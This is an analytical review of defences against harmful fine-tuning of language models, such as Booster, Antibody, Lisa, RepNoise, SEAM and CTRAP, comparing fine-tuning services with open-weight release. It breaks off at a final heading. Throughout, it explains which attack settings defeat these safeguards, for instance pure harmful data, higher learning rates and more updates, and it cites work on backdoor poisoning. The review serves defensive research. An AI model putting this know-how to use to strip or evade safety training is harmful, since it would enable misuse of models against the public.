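After fine-tuning on the default mixture, the model with ordinary safety training gave unsafe answers to 337 of the 1,000 test questions, and the model with Booster gave 83. Accuracy on SST2 was 93.12% without Booster and 93.23% with it, a difference of one film review out of 872. So under these conditions Booster removed about three quarters of the unsafe answers without measurably reducing accuracy on the customer's task.

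That difference is too large to be explained by which questions were in the test. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about three points for the higher score and two for the lower one. Variation between training runs is harder to judge, because the paper does not report repeated runs with different random seeds. In another of its experiments, which varied the number of harmful examples available to the defender, the harmful score is 4.0 rather than 8.3 at what appear to be the same settings. For GSM8K, the paper gives the score with ordinary safety training as 14.8 in one place and 23.2 in another. The direction of the result is convincing, but the 8.3 could easily have been several points higher or lower.

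The result also depends on Booster's own settings. With a simulated step of α = 0.5 instead of 0.1, the harmful score was 72.4, more than twice the score with no defence. Raising λ to 100 gave 77.2. Accuracy on SST2 stayed around 93% in both cases, so a provider that checked only the customer's task would not notice the failure. A provider can manage this sensitivity because it knows how it will fine-tune the model and can test the whole process before opening the service.

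Booster's model would probably still fail Rosati and colleagues' stricter test, which compares it with the safety-trained model before any attack. With purely benign customer data, the harmful scores were 1.3 for ordinary safety training and 1.9 for Booster, both well below 8.3.

The 8.3 result is therefore a comparison between two ways of safety-training Llama2-7B, Booster and ordinary safety training. When a provider then fine-tunes the model with LoRA for 2,000 small updates, on 900 film reviews and 100 harmful examples of a familiar kind, the Booster version gives far fewer harmful answers than the ordinary one. The experiment did not include a search for the training settings that would do the most damage, so 8.3 is not an upper limit on what someone could achieve with the same 100 examples.

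### The recipe in 2026

Researchers still use this test, often with the same numbers. *SLDR* (2026) uses the default mixture of 1,000 examples with *p* = 0.1 and trains for 20 epochs with the AdamW optimizer, a learning rate of 1e-5 and a batch size of 10. The stated reason is fair comparison with earlier work. This is a sound reason for any single paper, but it also means that a setting can stay in use for years without anyone defending it again. The main change is the classifier, which is now Meta's Llama-Guard-3-8B, so the harmful scores are not directly comparable with Booster's.

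Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, kept the learning rate, optimizer, number of epochs and LoRA rank. They made GSM8K the default task, doubled the harmful ratio to 0.2, used batches of 16 and averaged results over three random seeds. Their defence, Antibody, acts during both safety training and the customer's fine-tuning. It reduced the harmful score to 1.2, compared with 9.1 for Booster and 23.9 for ordinary safety training.

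Nguyen and colleagues also report that the BeaverTails subsets in earlier papers overlapped, so some of the same material could appear in safety training, the attack and the final test. This overlap could make a defence look better than it is, so they built three separate sets and reran the older defences.

Booster held up well on SST2 with *p* = 0.2, lowering the harmful score from 36.3 to 14.3, a cut of 61%. The original paper reported a drop from 61.7 to 25.5 for the same task and ratio, a cut of 59%. This is good evidence that Booster's advantage did not come from leaked test questions or one lucky run, at least for this model and these training settings. Vaccine had a harmful score of 44.2, which is worse than the undefended model's.

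Changing the model hurt Booster's performance much more. Entesari and Fazlyab kept Booster's learning rate, batch size and 20 epochs but tested it on Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their main experiments use a deliberately strong attack, with *p* = 0.5. At the usual *p* = 0.1, on Qwen-3.5-4B and SST2, Booster did slightly worse than ordinary safety training, with a harmful score of 49.3 compared with 43.7.

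Despite this result, Booster may still work on newer models. Entesari and Fazlyab took the defences' settings from the original papers where they could, and Booster is clearly sensitive to its settings. Their safety examples were also different, because they used any BeaverTails pair with a safe answer, even if that answer wasn't a refusal. But a provider that applied Booster's published settings to a new model without testing them could end up with less protection than it had before.

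Their results also show a problem with the first stage of the recipe. All three of their models already had safety training from their developers, and the researchers added the recipe's own. Before any harmful fine-tuning, this extra training lowered the harmful score of Qwen-3.5-4B from 43.0 to 35.0, but raised that of Qwen-3.5-9B from 43.4 to 54.6 and that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 55.3 to 78.6. Training on a few thousand safe answers was a reasonable way to give a plain Llama2-7B some safety training in 2024, but the same step can undo some of the developer's work on a finished chat model. Researchers then credit a defence with protecting a model that was already less safe than the version the developer released.

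*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, two of whose authors also led the work on Antibody, uses the mixed dataset only to simulate a fine-tuning service. This is the usual test on Llama-2-7B, with 1,000 GSM8K examples and *p* = 0.2. For open weights, the paper uses a separate test in which the attacker trains only on harmful examples and can vary the training settings.

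## Which results could carry over to open weights

Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't control how others train them. A defence that needs the company's help during or after fine-tuning therefore can't protect a downloaded copy from someone who wants to remove its safety training. This rules out using many published defences for open weights, including some with the best scores on the standard test.

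### Who has to run the defence

Huang and colleagues sort defences by when they act. Alignment-stage defences, such as Vaccine and Booster, change the weights before anyone else trains them. Fine-tuning-stage defences change the later training, for instance by mixing in safety examples, filtering the data or keeping the model close to its starting point. Post-fine-tuning defences repair the model after that training and before anyone uses it. Antidote, for example, looks for the weights responsible for harmful answers and sets them to zero.

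Lisa is an early fine-tuning-stage defence. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, developed it because Vaccine gave too little protection when a customer's task needed many updates. Training alternates between two phases. The provider first makes some updates on its own safety examples, then some on the customer's data, and repeats the cycle. In each phase, the provider tries to minimise

$$\ell(w)+\frac{\rho}{2}\,\|w-w_0\|^2$$

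Here ℓ is the loss on the safety examples in one phase and on the customer's data in the other, and *w*₀ is the weights at the end of the previous phase. In practice each phase runs for a fixed number of updates and doesn't reach the exact minimum. The squared term, with strength ρ, pulls the weights back towards *w*₀. Huang and colleagues added it because the weights otherwise drifted too far in each phase when the provider spent few updates on safety.

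Before adding that term, they varied how many of every 1,000 updates went to safety examples. The harmful score was 37.3 with 900 safety updates, 46.0 with 500, 48.4 with 100, and 51.6 with none, which is ordinary fine-tuning. A provider has to decide how much to spend on safety training for each customer, but someone who has downloaded the weights and wants harmful answers will skip it.

Antibody, from 2026, is a mixed case, because one part of it goes into the weights and the provider has to run the other. In the provider's part, each training example gets its own weight in the update. Let *x*ᵢ be the request in example *i*, *y*ᵢ the answer the customer supplied and *y*ᵣ a stock refusal. Nguyen and colleagues compute a score *r*ᵢ and turn it into a weight *v*ᵢ:

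$$r_i=\log\frac{P_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{P_\theta(y_r\mid x_i)},\qquad v_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

The sum covers the examples in the current batch, and τ controls how unequal the weights are. A safety-trained model still assigns a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer, so a harmful example gets a low score and has little influence on the update. As the model learns the customer's task, benign examples get higher scores and have more influence.

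An experiment that added Antibody's parts one at a time shows how much the provider contributes. On arithmetic problems (GSM8K) with a harmful ratio of 0.2, ordinary safety training gave a harmful score of 23.9. Flattening the harmful loss during safety training, much as Booster does, lowered the score to 13.0, and also reweighting the customer's examples lowered it to 4.4. Adding an extra loss during safety training, which teaches the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful update, lowered it to 1.2.

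A publisher could include the flattening and the extra loss in the released weights, but it couldn't make anyone use the reweighting. Nguyen and colleagues report no result for the flattening and the extra loss without the reweighting. When they added the extra loss to Booster and used ordinary fine-tuning, the harmful score fell from 9.1 to 5.3 with 1,000 training examples but rose from 44.5 to 48.5 with 2,500. They didn't design this loss to work without the reweighting.

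The table gives their scores for whole defences on the same GSM8K test.

| Defence | Harmful score after the customer's fine-tuning | Does it act on a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 23.9 | Yes |
| Vaccine | 23.6 | Yes |
| Booster | 9.1 | Yes |
| Lisa | 5.9 | Only if the person training the model runs it |
| Antibody | 1.2 | The part in the weights does; the reweighting needs someone to run it |

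The two best defences in this comparison both rely on the provider. For protection against an unwilling user, only alignment-stage defences are candidates. (Filtering dangerous text out of the pre-training data would also survive release, but the standard recipe starts from a finished base model and doesn't test this.)

### Why a failure carries over and a success does not

Suppose a company puts an alignment-stage defence into a model and offers the same weights in two ways, through a fine-tuning service and as a download. Let *S* be the set of attacks open to a customer of the service and *W* the set open to someone who has the weights. If harm(*a*) is the harmfulness of the model that results from attack *a*, the worst-case harm over a set of attacks *A* is

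$$H(A)=\max_{a\in A}\ \text{harm}(a)$$

Someone with the weights can imitate the service by running the same training on the same data, so every attack in *S* is also in *W*. Adding more options can't lower a maximum:

$$S\subseteq W\ \Rightarrow\ H(S)\le H(W)$$

Someone with the weights can break any defence that a customer can break through the service, and might also break one that no customer can.

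This argument is about what is possible, regardless of cost. A service supplies the computers, but someone who downloads a very large model has to find their own, so a person with little money might be unable to afford some of *W*. Cost makes little difference for the models used in most of these experiments, which have seven to nine billion parameters.

The standard recipe doesn't measure *H*(*S*) either. It measures the harm from a single attack, *a*₀, with one dataset and one set of training settings:

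$$\text{harm}(a_0)\ \le\ H(S)\ \le\ H(W)$$

Booster's harmful score of 8.3 in the original paper is therefore only a lower bound on worst-case harm in both settings. A bad score is more useful to a publisher. Vaccine scored 44.2 in Nguyen and colleagues' rerun, so a company thinking of publishing those weights would know that at least one easy attack does that much harm. The result applies only to that model, though, and Vaccine might do better with better settings.

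The inequality allows *H*(*S*) and *H*(*W*) to be nearly equal for some defence, but there is reason to doubt that they are for current ones. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed fifteen defences and found that each was designed for a limited attacker. For example, Vaccine protects against disturbances up to a fixed size, Booster simulates one harmful update, and RepNoise scrambles the internal response that the model has to harmful text at release. Once the weights are public, an attacker can train the model further than the designers prepared for. Zloczower and colleagues also tested six defences on each of four base models, training on harmful examples alone at three learning rates. All 72 runs made the model more harmful than it was at release.

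*W* also includes changes that involve no training, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that safeguards designed to resist harmful fine-tuning remain brittle under these.

Harm from ordinary use is also worth knowing about. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, separate the worst-case security problem of whether any adversary can remove a safeguard from the average-case safety problem of whether an ordinary user is likely to remove it by accident. They say that stakeholders mostly want both problems solved but care more about security, because a single capable adversary could cause critical harm.

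They also describe a way to make an honest security claim without defeating every possible attack. Some safes carry a TL-15 rating, which means the safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover longer attacks or other tools. A developer could likewise name a smaller set of attacks within *W* and test thoroughly against those. A rating of this kind for a defense that passes the standard recipe would cover one dataset, one optimizer, one learning rate and about 2,000 updates. It would be accurate, but few people worried about misuse would find it reassuring.

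### Are closed models with fine-tuning much like open ones?

According to Stanford HAI's policy brief, a fine-tuning service brings a closed model much closer to an open one in risk. This seems to support the opposite conclusion, that *S* and *W* might be similar enough in practice for a success in one to be good evidence about the other.

The brief relied on the 2023 attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat, which show that *H*(*S*) was already high. When customers can get harmful answers to most requests, the extra freedom of having the weights can't add much. The two kinds of access carried similar risk because both models were nearly undefended against fine-tuning.

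A defence that works in a service changes this. By reducing the harm that customers can do, it can open a gap between what they can achieve and what someone with the weights can. The brief's argument is therefore a good reason to expect failures in both settings, which the inclusion argument already predicts, but it doesn't support the idea that a successful defence will carry over. The brief didn't suggest that one would, and it warned that no existing method could guarantee protection for either kind of model.

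The paper advised policymakers to focus on how people use models, on sharing information and on reducing risks, and less on whether a model is open or closed. That was sensible when neither kind had a good defence. It becomes less convincing as fine-tuning-stage defences improve, because providers can use them but publishers of weights can't impose them. But a service that lets customers write their own training loop gives up much of this advantage, so the label "closed" isn't a reliable guide to how well a model is defended.

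### What a carry-over claim has to assume

Anyone who wants to use a success on the standard recipe as evidence about open weights needs four premises:

- The published weights are the ones the researchers tested, and they contain the whole defence.
- The attacker's data is comparable to the data in the test.
- The attacker's training is comparable to the training in the test.
- Publishers and providers mean the same thing by a successful defence.

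The premise about the weights can fail even for an alignment-stage defence. Most of the tests add safety training to the base version of Llama2-7B. Meta has published that base version, so someone who wants a Llama2-7B without refusals can download it instead of the defended copy. A defence in the weights is only useful if the publisher keeps the undefended version private. A publisher would also have to test the defence on its own model, since Booster with its published settings did slightly worse than ordinary safety training on Qwen-3.5-4B.

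The premises about data and training may not hold for someone with the weights, who can train on harmful examples alone, without the film reviews, and change every training setting. Researchers can find out by experiment how much this matters.

The premise about success is different because the disagreement is partly over what the defender wants. That disagreement is clearest in defences that deliberately ruin the model.

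### Defences that ruin the model

*Self-Destructing Models* (2022) proposed making a model's parameters as harmless as possible even when people have full access to them. The model should be harder to adapt to harmful uses but still easy to adapt to harmless ones. The paper's method, MLAC, was an early example of training against simulated fine-tuning. The paper tested whether MLAC could stop a language model from learning to extract demographic information about people.

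Newer methods go further and try to destroy the model's general abilities if someone trains it on harmful data. *CTRAP* (2025) uses the same kind of simulated harmful update as Booster but with a different goal. Let *f* be the loss on safety examples and *h* the loss on harmful ones. The training objective is

$$\min_{w}\ f(w)+\lambda\,C\big(w-\alpha\nabla h(w)\big)$$

Here *C* is the loss on a set of ordinary questions whose target answers are gibberish. In one example from Huang and colleagues' survey, the question is what 1+1 equals, and the target answer is the word "error" repeated. The released model is meant to answer normally, but to start giving everyone error messages after a harmful update.

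Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, take a more direct route with a method called SEAM. Let *g*ₕ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and *g*ᵦ the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. A harmful training step of size η changes the ordinary loss *L*ᵦ by about

$$\Delta L_b\approx-\eta\,g_h\cdot g_b=-\eta\,\|g_h\|\,\|g_b\|\cos(g_h,g_b)$$

SEAM trains the model so that the gradients for harmful answers and for other tasks point in opposite directions. Every step towards harmful answers then makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM also raises the initial loss on harmful answers, so the attacker needs more steps, which damage the model further.

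Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the weights and can choose the optimizer and the learning rate. In one experiment, they built the defence using seven of the BeaverTails dataset's 14 categories of harm and attacked with examples from the other seven. They measured harmfulness with a classifier and general ability by the average score on four standard tests.

| Model and learning rate of the attack | Harmfulness | General ability |
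|---|---|---|
| Undefended, before the attack | 5.0 | 51.6 |
| Undefended, 2e-5 | 27.1 | 51.9 |
| Undefended, 2e-4 | 77.5 | 48.9 |
| SEAM, before the attack | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| SEAM, 2e-5 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| SEAM, 2e-4 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

At the higher learning rate, attacking the undefended model produces a capable model that gives harmful answers, while attacking the SEAM model produces one that scores close to chance on some of the tests. The mildest attack, at 2e-5, did better. It narrowly met the standard for success that Wang and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, which is harmfulness above 10 and general ability above 30.

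Whether a ruined model counts as a success depends on who is defending it.

| What the fine-tuned model does | For the provider of a service | For the publisher of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests and does ordinary tasks well | Success | Success |
| Does nothing well | Failure, because the customer's product is useless | Success against an attacker, though an honest user may also lose a model |
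| Answers harmful requests and does ordinary tasks well | Failure | Failure |

A customer who uploaded old chat logs containing some harmful messages would pay for a model that the trap had broken. This fails the survey's stability condition, which requires the fine-tuned model to still do the customer's task, so it is a little odd that *CTRAP* presents its trap as a response to the risks of fine-tuning services. A provider that can detect harmful data would do better to reject the upload.

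Such a customer might not trigger SEAM's loss of general ability. When a fifth of the training data was harmful and the rest benign, the model kept its general ability and its harmfulness score reached only 9.5. Fine-tuning on clean data also worked normally, with 94.4% accuracy on film reviews for SEAM and 94.0% for the undefended model. This benefits honest users, but a mixed dataset may never test the loss of ability that makes the defence interesting for open weights.

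The recipe's measurements are also a poor fit for these defences. Fine-tune accuracy on film reviews only requires a one-word answer, so it could stay high in a model that can no longer hold a conversation. Since nonsense can also count as safe, a publisher can't tell from a low harmful score whether the model refuses or has collapsed. Distinguishing the two takes a separate test of general ability, such as those Wang and colleagues and Zloczower and colleagues used.

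For a publisher, the trap's main weakness is that an attacker can keep a copy of the original file. Wang and colleagues found that a collapsed SEAM model was extremely hard to restore, but an attacker with the original can start again from it and try gentler settings. The trap therefore gives lasting protection only if every attack within an attacker's means either fails to produce harmful answers or ruins the model. Wang and colleagues tested a few attacks designed with the defence in mind, but left for future work attacks that pursue a specific harmful task while preserving the model's abilities.

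Later tests suggest that the trap can fail even without a specially designed attack. Zloczower and colleagues applied CTRAP to the model Zephyr-7B-β and trained it on harmful examples alone. At their highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 on a scale from 0 to 1, while general ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501, so the attacker still had a working model.

The reverse happened with VAA, a defence designed to preserve refusals, not to destroy anything. When Zloczower and colleagues attacked a VAA-defended Qwen3-8B at the same learning rate, general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255 and harmfulness ended at 0.241. A defence's design is evidently not enough to predict how it will fail, so knowing its category can't replace testing it. Each of these results comes from a single run.

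### Accidents, costs and rankings

A researcher who tests a defence with the standard recipe can fairly reply that no one claimed the defence was secure in the worst case. The recipe might still support weaker claims about open weights.

The most promising is about accidents. Most people who fine-tune a downloaded model presumably aren't trying to remove its refusals. For them the relevant quantity is an average. If μ(*a*) is the share of users who train the model in way *a*, the average harm is

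$$\bar H=\sum_{a}\mu(a)\,\text{harm}(a)$$

The inclusion argument doesn't apply to average harm. People who download weights have more options than customers of a service, but they may mostly use ordinary settings, so average harm could be higher or lower than in a service. A result from the recipe carries over to the extent that the recipe's data and settings resemble the ones these users choose. Researchers could check this by looking at how people have trained publicly shared models.

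The standard test is more informative about accidental damage when a user trains on some harmful examples without noticing them than when all the data is benign. When Nguyen and colleagues used only benign arithmetic problems, the harmful score was 2.1 with ordinary safety training and 1.4 with Booster, so there was almost no damage to prevent.

Fine-tuning-stage defences are also useful when the user is willing to run them. A publisher could release a training script with Lisa built in, and a firm that wants to keep its model's refusals would have a good reason to use it. A fair comparison should therefore include defences from all three stages when it tests protection against accidents, but not when it tests protection against misuse.

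Another possible claim is that a defence raises the attacker's costs. *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced RepNoise, aims for what Rosati and colleagues called weak resistance, making even the shortest successful attack as long as possible. If φ is the level of harm that counts as success, the cheapest successful attack in a set *A* costs

$$c(A)=\min\{\text{cost}(a):\ a\in A,\ \text{harm}(a)>\phi\}$$

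Enlarging the set of attacks can't raise the minimum, so *c*(*W*) ≤ *c*(*S*) when both use the same unit, such as training steps. The least effort needed for an attack through a service is therefore only an upper limit on the least effort needed by someone with the weights. A good score on the recipe is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that one attack with about 2,000 updates wasn't enough. Another kind of attack might succeed with less effort.

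Qi and colleagues accept that some defences may increase the average effort an attack takes and have some value even if they don't improve worst-case security. That value depends on how much more effort is needed. In most of the defended runs in Zloczower and colleagues' tests, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, as it did in the undefended model. Extra effort also protects less than it seems to if one person can do the work and share the modified weights, because no one else has to repeat it.

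The remaining claim is only that one defence is better than another. This ranking might stay the same for open weights, but the inclusion argument doesn't guarantee it, because the gap between *H*(*S*) and *H*(*W*) can differ from one defence to another.

Antibody's full method did much better than Booster, but its flattening step alone, which is the part most like Booster, did worse (13.0 compared with 9.1). This evidence favours Antibody for a fine-tuning service but gives no clear reason to prefer it when publishing weights.

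Differences between defences can also nearly disappear under a stronger attack. Zloczower and colleagues defended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six ways and trained each version for 3,375 updates on harmful examples. At the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

VAA is the one clear exception in the same study. It kept the harmfulness of Zephyr-7B-β at or below 0.069 throughout every attack, but even before any attack, the defended model's general ability was only 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended one. Many users would refuse to download such a model, and it would fail the requirement in Rosati and colleagues' framework that a released model keep its abilities.

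The recipe can still help someone choose which defences to test for open weights. It takes little compute, and a defence that does no better than ordinary safety training against a mild attack probably doesn't justify the extra compute needed to test it against a harsher one. Self-destructing defences are an exception, because their main benefit may not appear in either of the recipe's two measurements.

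## Does it matter that harmful data is mixed with benign data?

A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads harmful examples mixed with data for a task, while someone who has the weights can train on harmful examples alone. For the same number of updates, purely harmful data does far more damage than the usual mixture, and Booster's advantage can disappear. But adding benign examples to a fixed set of harmful ones doesn't weaken the attack if training still uses every example the same number of times.

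### What mixing does to an update

Let *g*ᵦ be the average gradient of the loss on benign examples and *g*ₕ the average gradient on harmful ones. With a harmful ratio *p*, the expected gradient is

$$\bar g=(1-p)\,g_b+p\,g_h$$

A plain gradient step of size η then changes the harmful loss *h* by about

$$\Delta h\approx-\eta\left[\,p\,\|g_h\|^2+(1-p)\,g_b\cdot g_h\,\right]$$

At *p* = 1 only the first term is left. At *p* = 0.1 that term is a tenth as large, and the second term depends on the benign task. If the two gradients are at right angles, the benign examples don't affect the harmful loss, which falls a tenth as much with each update. The benign task helps the attack if the gradients point partly the same way, and slows it if they point in partly opposite directions. The second term cancels the first when *g*ᵦ · *g*ₕ equals −‖*g*ₕ‖²/9.

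Harmful examples that make up a tenth of the data can supply more than a tenth of the update. Ordinary safety training makes harmful answers very improbable, and an improbable answer usually produces a large gradient. If harmful gradients were five times as long as benign ones, the harmful part of the average would be 0.5 times the length of a benign gradient, and the benign part 0.9 times. The benign part probably also shrinks once the model has learned to label film reviews, giving the harmful part more influence later in the run.

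The standard recipe uses AdamW, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients. Making every gradient ten times smaller would therefore leave the updates almost unchanged. Small harmful gradients protect the model mainly when they are mixed with larger gradients from benign data.

Purely harmful data is a problem for Booster and other defences that flatten the harmful loss. Nguyen and colleagues argue that flattening makes harmful gradients negligible at the start of fine-tuning, so a mixed batch effectively trains the model only on benign data. When all the data is harmful, no benign gradients outweigh the harmful ones, and AdamW should scale the harmful ones back up.

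Antibody's reweighting also depends on benign data. The weights in each batch add up to one, so if a batch has no benign examples, the harmful ones get all the weight, even when a provider is running the defence.

### Does the benign part help or hinder?

Mixing in benign data slightly hinders the attack in the default test, because training on film reviews raises the harmful loss a little. Huang and colleagues suggest that a future defence could strengthen this effect so that benign updates offset harmful ones. Such a defence might help a provider, but an attacker with the weights could defeat it by leaving out the benign data.

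The choice of film reviews as the benign data probably matters. According to Nguyen and colleagues' analysis, training on one example changes the loss on another mainly when the model's responses to the two depend on its weights in similar ways. A one-word verdict on a film has little in common with an answer to a harmful question, but general instructions and answers are closer. Guo and colleagues selected the 100 benign examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. Fine-tuning on these did less damage than using a random 100, but the models still gave harmful answers more than 52% of the time. These runs changed all the weights under aggressive settings, so the effect in the recipe would be smaller.

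Booster does much worse when the customer's task is following general instructions. On AlpacaEval its harmful score was 36.7, compared with 40.7 for ordinary safety training, whereas on film reviews the scores were 8.3 and 33.7. The difference may not be due to the task alone, because the AlpacaEval run went through its data 100 times instead of 20.

Harmless training can also make a later attack more effective. In *Representation Noising*, an undefended Llama-2-7b-chat reached a harmfulness score of 0.47, on a scale from 0 to 1, after training on 1,000 harmful examples. When the researchers first trained the model on one of five harmless tasks, such as turning restaurant descriptions into structured data, the same attack raised the score to between 0.55 and 0.75. The harmless training alone had not made the model more harmful.

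*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) measured the conflict directly in a mixture with *p* = 0.25 and found that the gradient on the customer's data consistently pointed against the gradient that preserves safety. The measurement combines the benign and harmful examples, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the conflict. The paper's method removes the conflicting part of each update, which again requires control of the training loop.

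### Protection shrinks as the dose grows

Huang and colleagues tested Booster with different harmful ratios and amounts of data. All the runs below used film reviews and 20 passes through the data.

| Examples (*n*) | Harmful ratio (*p*) | Harmful examples | Updates | Harmful score, ordinary safety training | Harmful score, Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
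| 1,000 | 0.05 | 50 | 2,000 | 21.9 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 2,000 | 33.7 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 150 | 2,000 | 49.3 | 14.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 200 | 2,000 | 61.7 | 25.5 |
| 500 | 0.1 | 50 | 1,000 | 13.6 | 3.8 |
| 1,500 | 0.1 | 150 | 3,000 | 63.9 | 20.1 |
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 200 | 4,000 | 74.0 | 33.6 |
| 2,500 | 0.1 | 250 | 5,000 | 75.3 | 50.9 |

Booster beats ordinary safety training in every run with harmful data. It removes about three quarters of the harmful answers at the default settings but only about a third with 2,500 examples, and the model then still answers half of the harmful questions. Accuracy on film reviews was slightly higher with 2,500 examples than with 1,000 (94.6% compared with 93.2%), so even an honest customer would have a reason to upload the larger set.

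Huang and colleagues call the rise with *p* a "common weakness" of alignment-stage defences. Nguyen and colleagues found the same trend on arithmetic problems, averaging over three runs. Booster's score rose from 1.4 with clean data to 13.5 at *p* = 0.25. A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), also reports that defences of this type have diminishing returns at high harmful ratios.

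The table also allows a comparison that separates the number of harmful examples from their share. With 200 harmful examples, Booster scored 25.5 when there were 800 film reviews and 33.6 when there were 1,800. More dilution went with more damage. The same is true at 50 and 150 harmful examples, and for all five methods in Huang and colleagues' experiments, which makes fifteen comparisons out of fifteen. On arithmetic problems the gap is wider: with 200 harmful examples, Booster's score rose from 17.3 to 38.5 when the total went from 1,000 to 2,000. (Lisa is an exception on arithmetic, perhaps because it keeps training on safety examples throughout.)

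The likely reason is that the number of passes stayed at 20, so the model saw each harmful example just as often in the larger dataset. Dilution reduced the harmful content of each update, but the extra reviews offset this by increasing the number of updates.

Research on backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a secret trigger appears, suggests the same thing. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo on varying amounts of clean and poisoned data. The attacks' success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data.

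Dilution has some effect at low doses. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studied examples that weaken safety even though a content audit flagged none of them. When these examples made up a small share of a dataset fixed at 1,000 examples, they had little or no stable effect. But adding increasing amounts of ordinary data to 1,000 of these examples only partly reversed the damage.

### Taking the benign data out

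*CTRAP* tested defences on both mixed and purely harmful data, using the recipe's optimizer, learning rate and 20 passes. In this table, each run on the model Gemma2-9B used 500 examples and therefore 1,000 updates.

| Harmful share of the 500 examples | Ordinary safety training | Booster |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 9.4 | 6.5 |
| 25% | 28.4 | 19.4 |
| 100% | 65.5 | 66.9 |

Booster lowers the harmful score by about a third when 25% of the fine-tuning data is harmful, and not at all when all of it is. *CTRAP* seems to have swapped the harmful-only results for Booster and RepNoise in one of its tables, so Booster's harmful-only score may actually be 62.6, which would still mean almost no protection. Careless reimplementation is unlikely to explain the weak result, since Tiansheng Huang, who led the work on Booster, also co-wrote *CTRAP*.

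Removing the benign data without replacing it has the opposite effect. With ordinary safety training, 100 harmful examples alone gave a score of 7.1, while the same number mixed with 400 film reviews gave 22.3. The harmful-only run had just 200 updates. Someone who only deleted the film reviews from the recipe could get an easier test.

A service customer who can't raise the number of passes might therefore gain from padding the data. An attacker with the weights doesn't need padding, because they can run more updates on the harmful examples or collect more of them. BeaverTails alone has thousands. They might still add some benign data to preserve the model's general abilities, in whatever amount suited the attack.

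### When nobody screens the data

Vaccine's advantage over ordinary safety training shrank from 9.8 points at *p* = 0.05 to 7.0 at 0.1 and 3.4 at 0.2. Huang and colleagues responded that a provider screening the data would notice a high ratio of harmful data more easily.

A provider can reasonably judge its alignment-stage defence on data with a small harmful share, and better screening has strengthened the case for this because less harmful data gets through to training. *GradShield* (2026) filters the customer's data before training and was tested on 1,000-example datasets in which 10% to 90% of the examples were harmful. At 90%, it cut the success rate of harmful requests from 0.97 to 0.25.

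The argument doesn't apply to downloaded weights, because the attacker doesn't submit the data to anyone. In a service, benign examples can teach the model a task the customer wants and can make the upload look innocent. A person who only wants harmful answers from a local copy needs neither. The low ratio in the recipe reflects what a provider would probably let through, so without a provider there is no reason to expect *p* to be 0.1.

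Recent work on fine-tuning services still assumes that harmful data is mixed with benign data. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), the defender prepares the model without seeing the customer's data or knowing *p*, and aims to preserve safety over a range of values of *p*. For open weights, that range would have to include *p* = 1.

### RepNoise, a defence tested on harmful data alone

Rosati and colleagues published RepNoise in May 2024 as a defence for released or stolen weights. It tries to remove the information about harmful text that ordinary safety training leaves in the model, which fine-tuning can otherwise quickly recover. Its loss has three parts:

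$$\mathcal L=\ell_{\text{harmless}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}}-\beta\,\ell_{\text{harmful}}$$

The first part keeps the model good at harmless text. The second pushes its internal representations of harmful text towards random noise, layer by layer. The third raises the loss on harmful answers, which is why it has a minus sign. The second and third parts are both necessary. Under the strongest attack in the main experiments, harmfulness was 0.12 with the full method, 0.71 without the second part and 0.74 without the third.

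The attacks fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama-2-7b-chat for one epoch on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions with compliant answers from BeaverTails, with no benign task data mixed in. Before any attack, the model's harmfulness was 0.05 with or without a defence.

| Defence | 1,000 examples, learning rate 3e-5 | 10,000 examples, 3e-5 | 1,000 examples, 8e-5 | 10,000 examples, 8e-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
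| None | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Vaccine (ρ = 1) | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Vaccine helped only against the mildest of these attacks, while RepNoise withstood all of them. RepNoise lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general ability, only from 0.46 to 0.45, and the model could still learn harmless tasks.

These results are a best case for the defence, because the defender trained on the same examples the attacker used. But this overlap made little difference. When the researchers built the defence on half of a set of examples and attacked with the other half, harmfulness stayed between 0.08 and 0.12.

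Changing the dataset made the attack far more effective. The researchers trained the defended model 25 times over on 100 examples built from the harmful questions that Qi and colleagues had used in 2023. Harmfulness reached 0.74, compared with 0.06 when they did the same with 100 BeaverTails examples. The defence failed against these 100 unfamiliar examples even though it had withstood 10,000 familiar ones. Leaving out the benign data makes a test more like an open-weight attack, but the test still isn't thorough if the harmful data comes from the defender's own source.

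### Why RepNoise scores badly in the recipe

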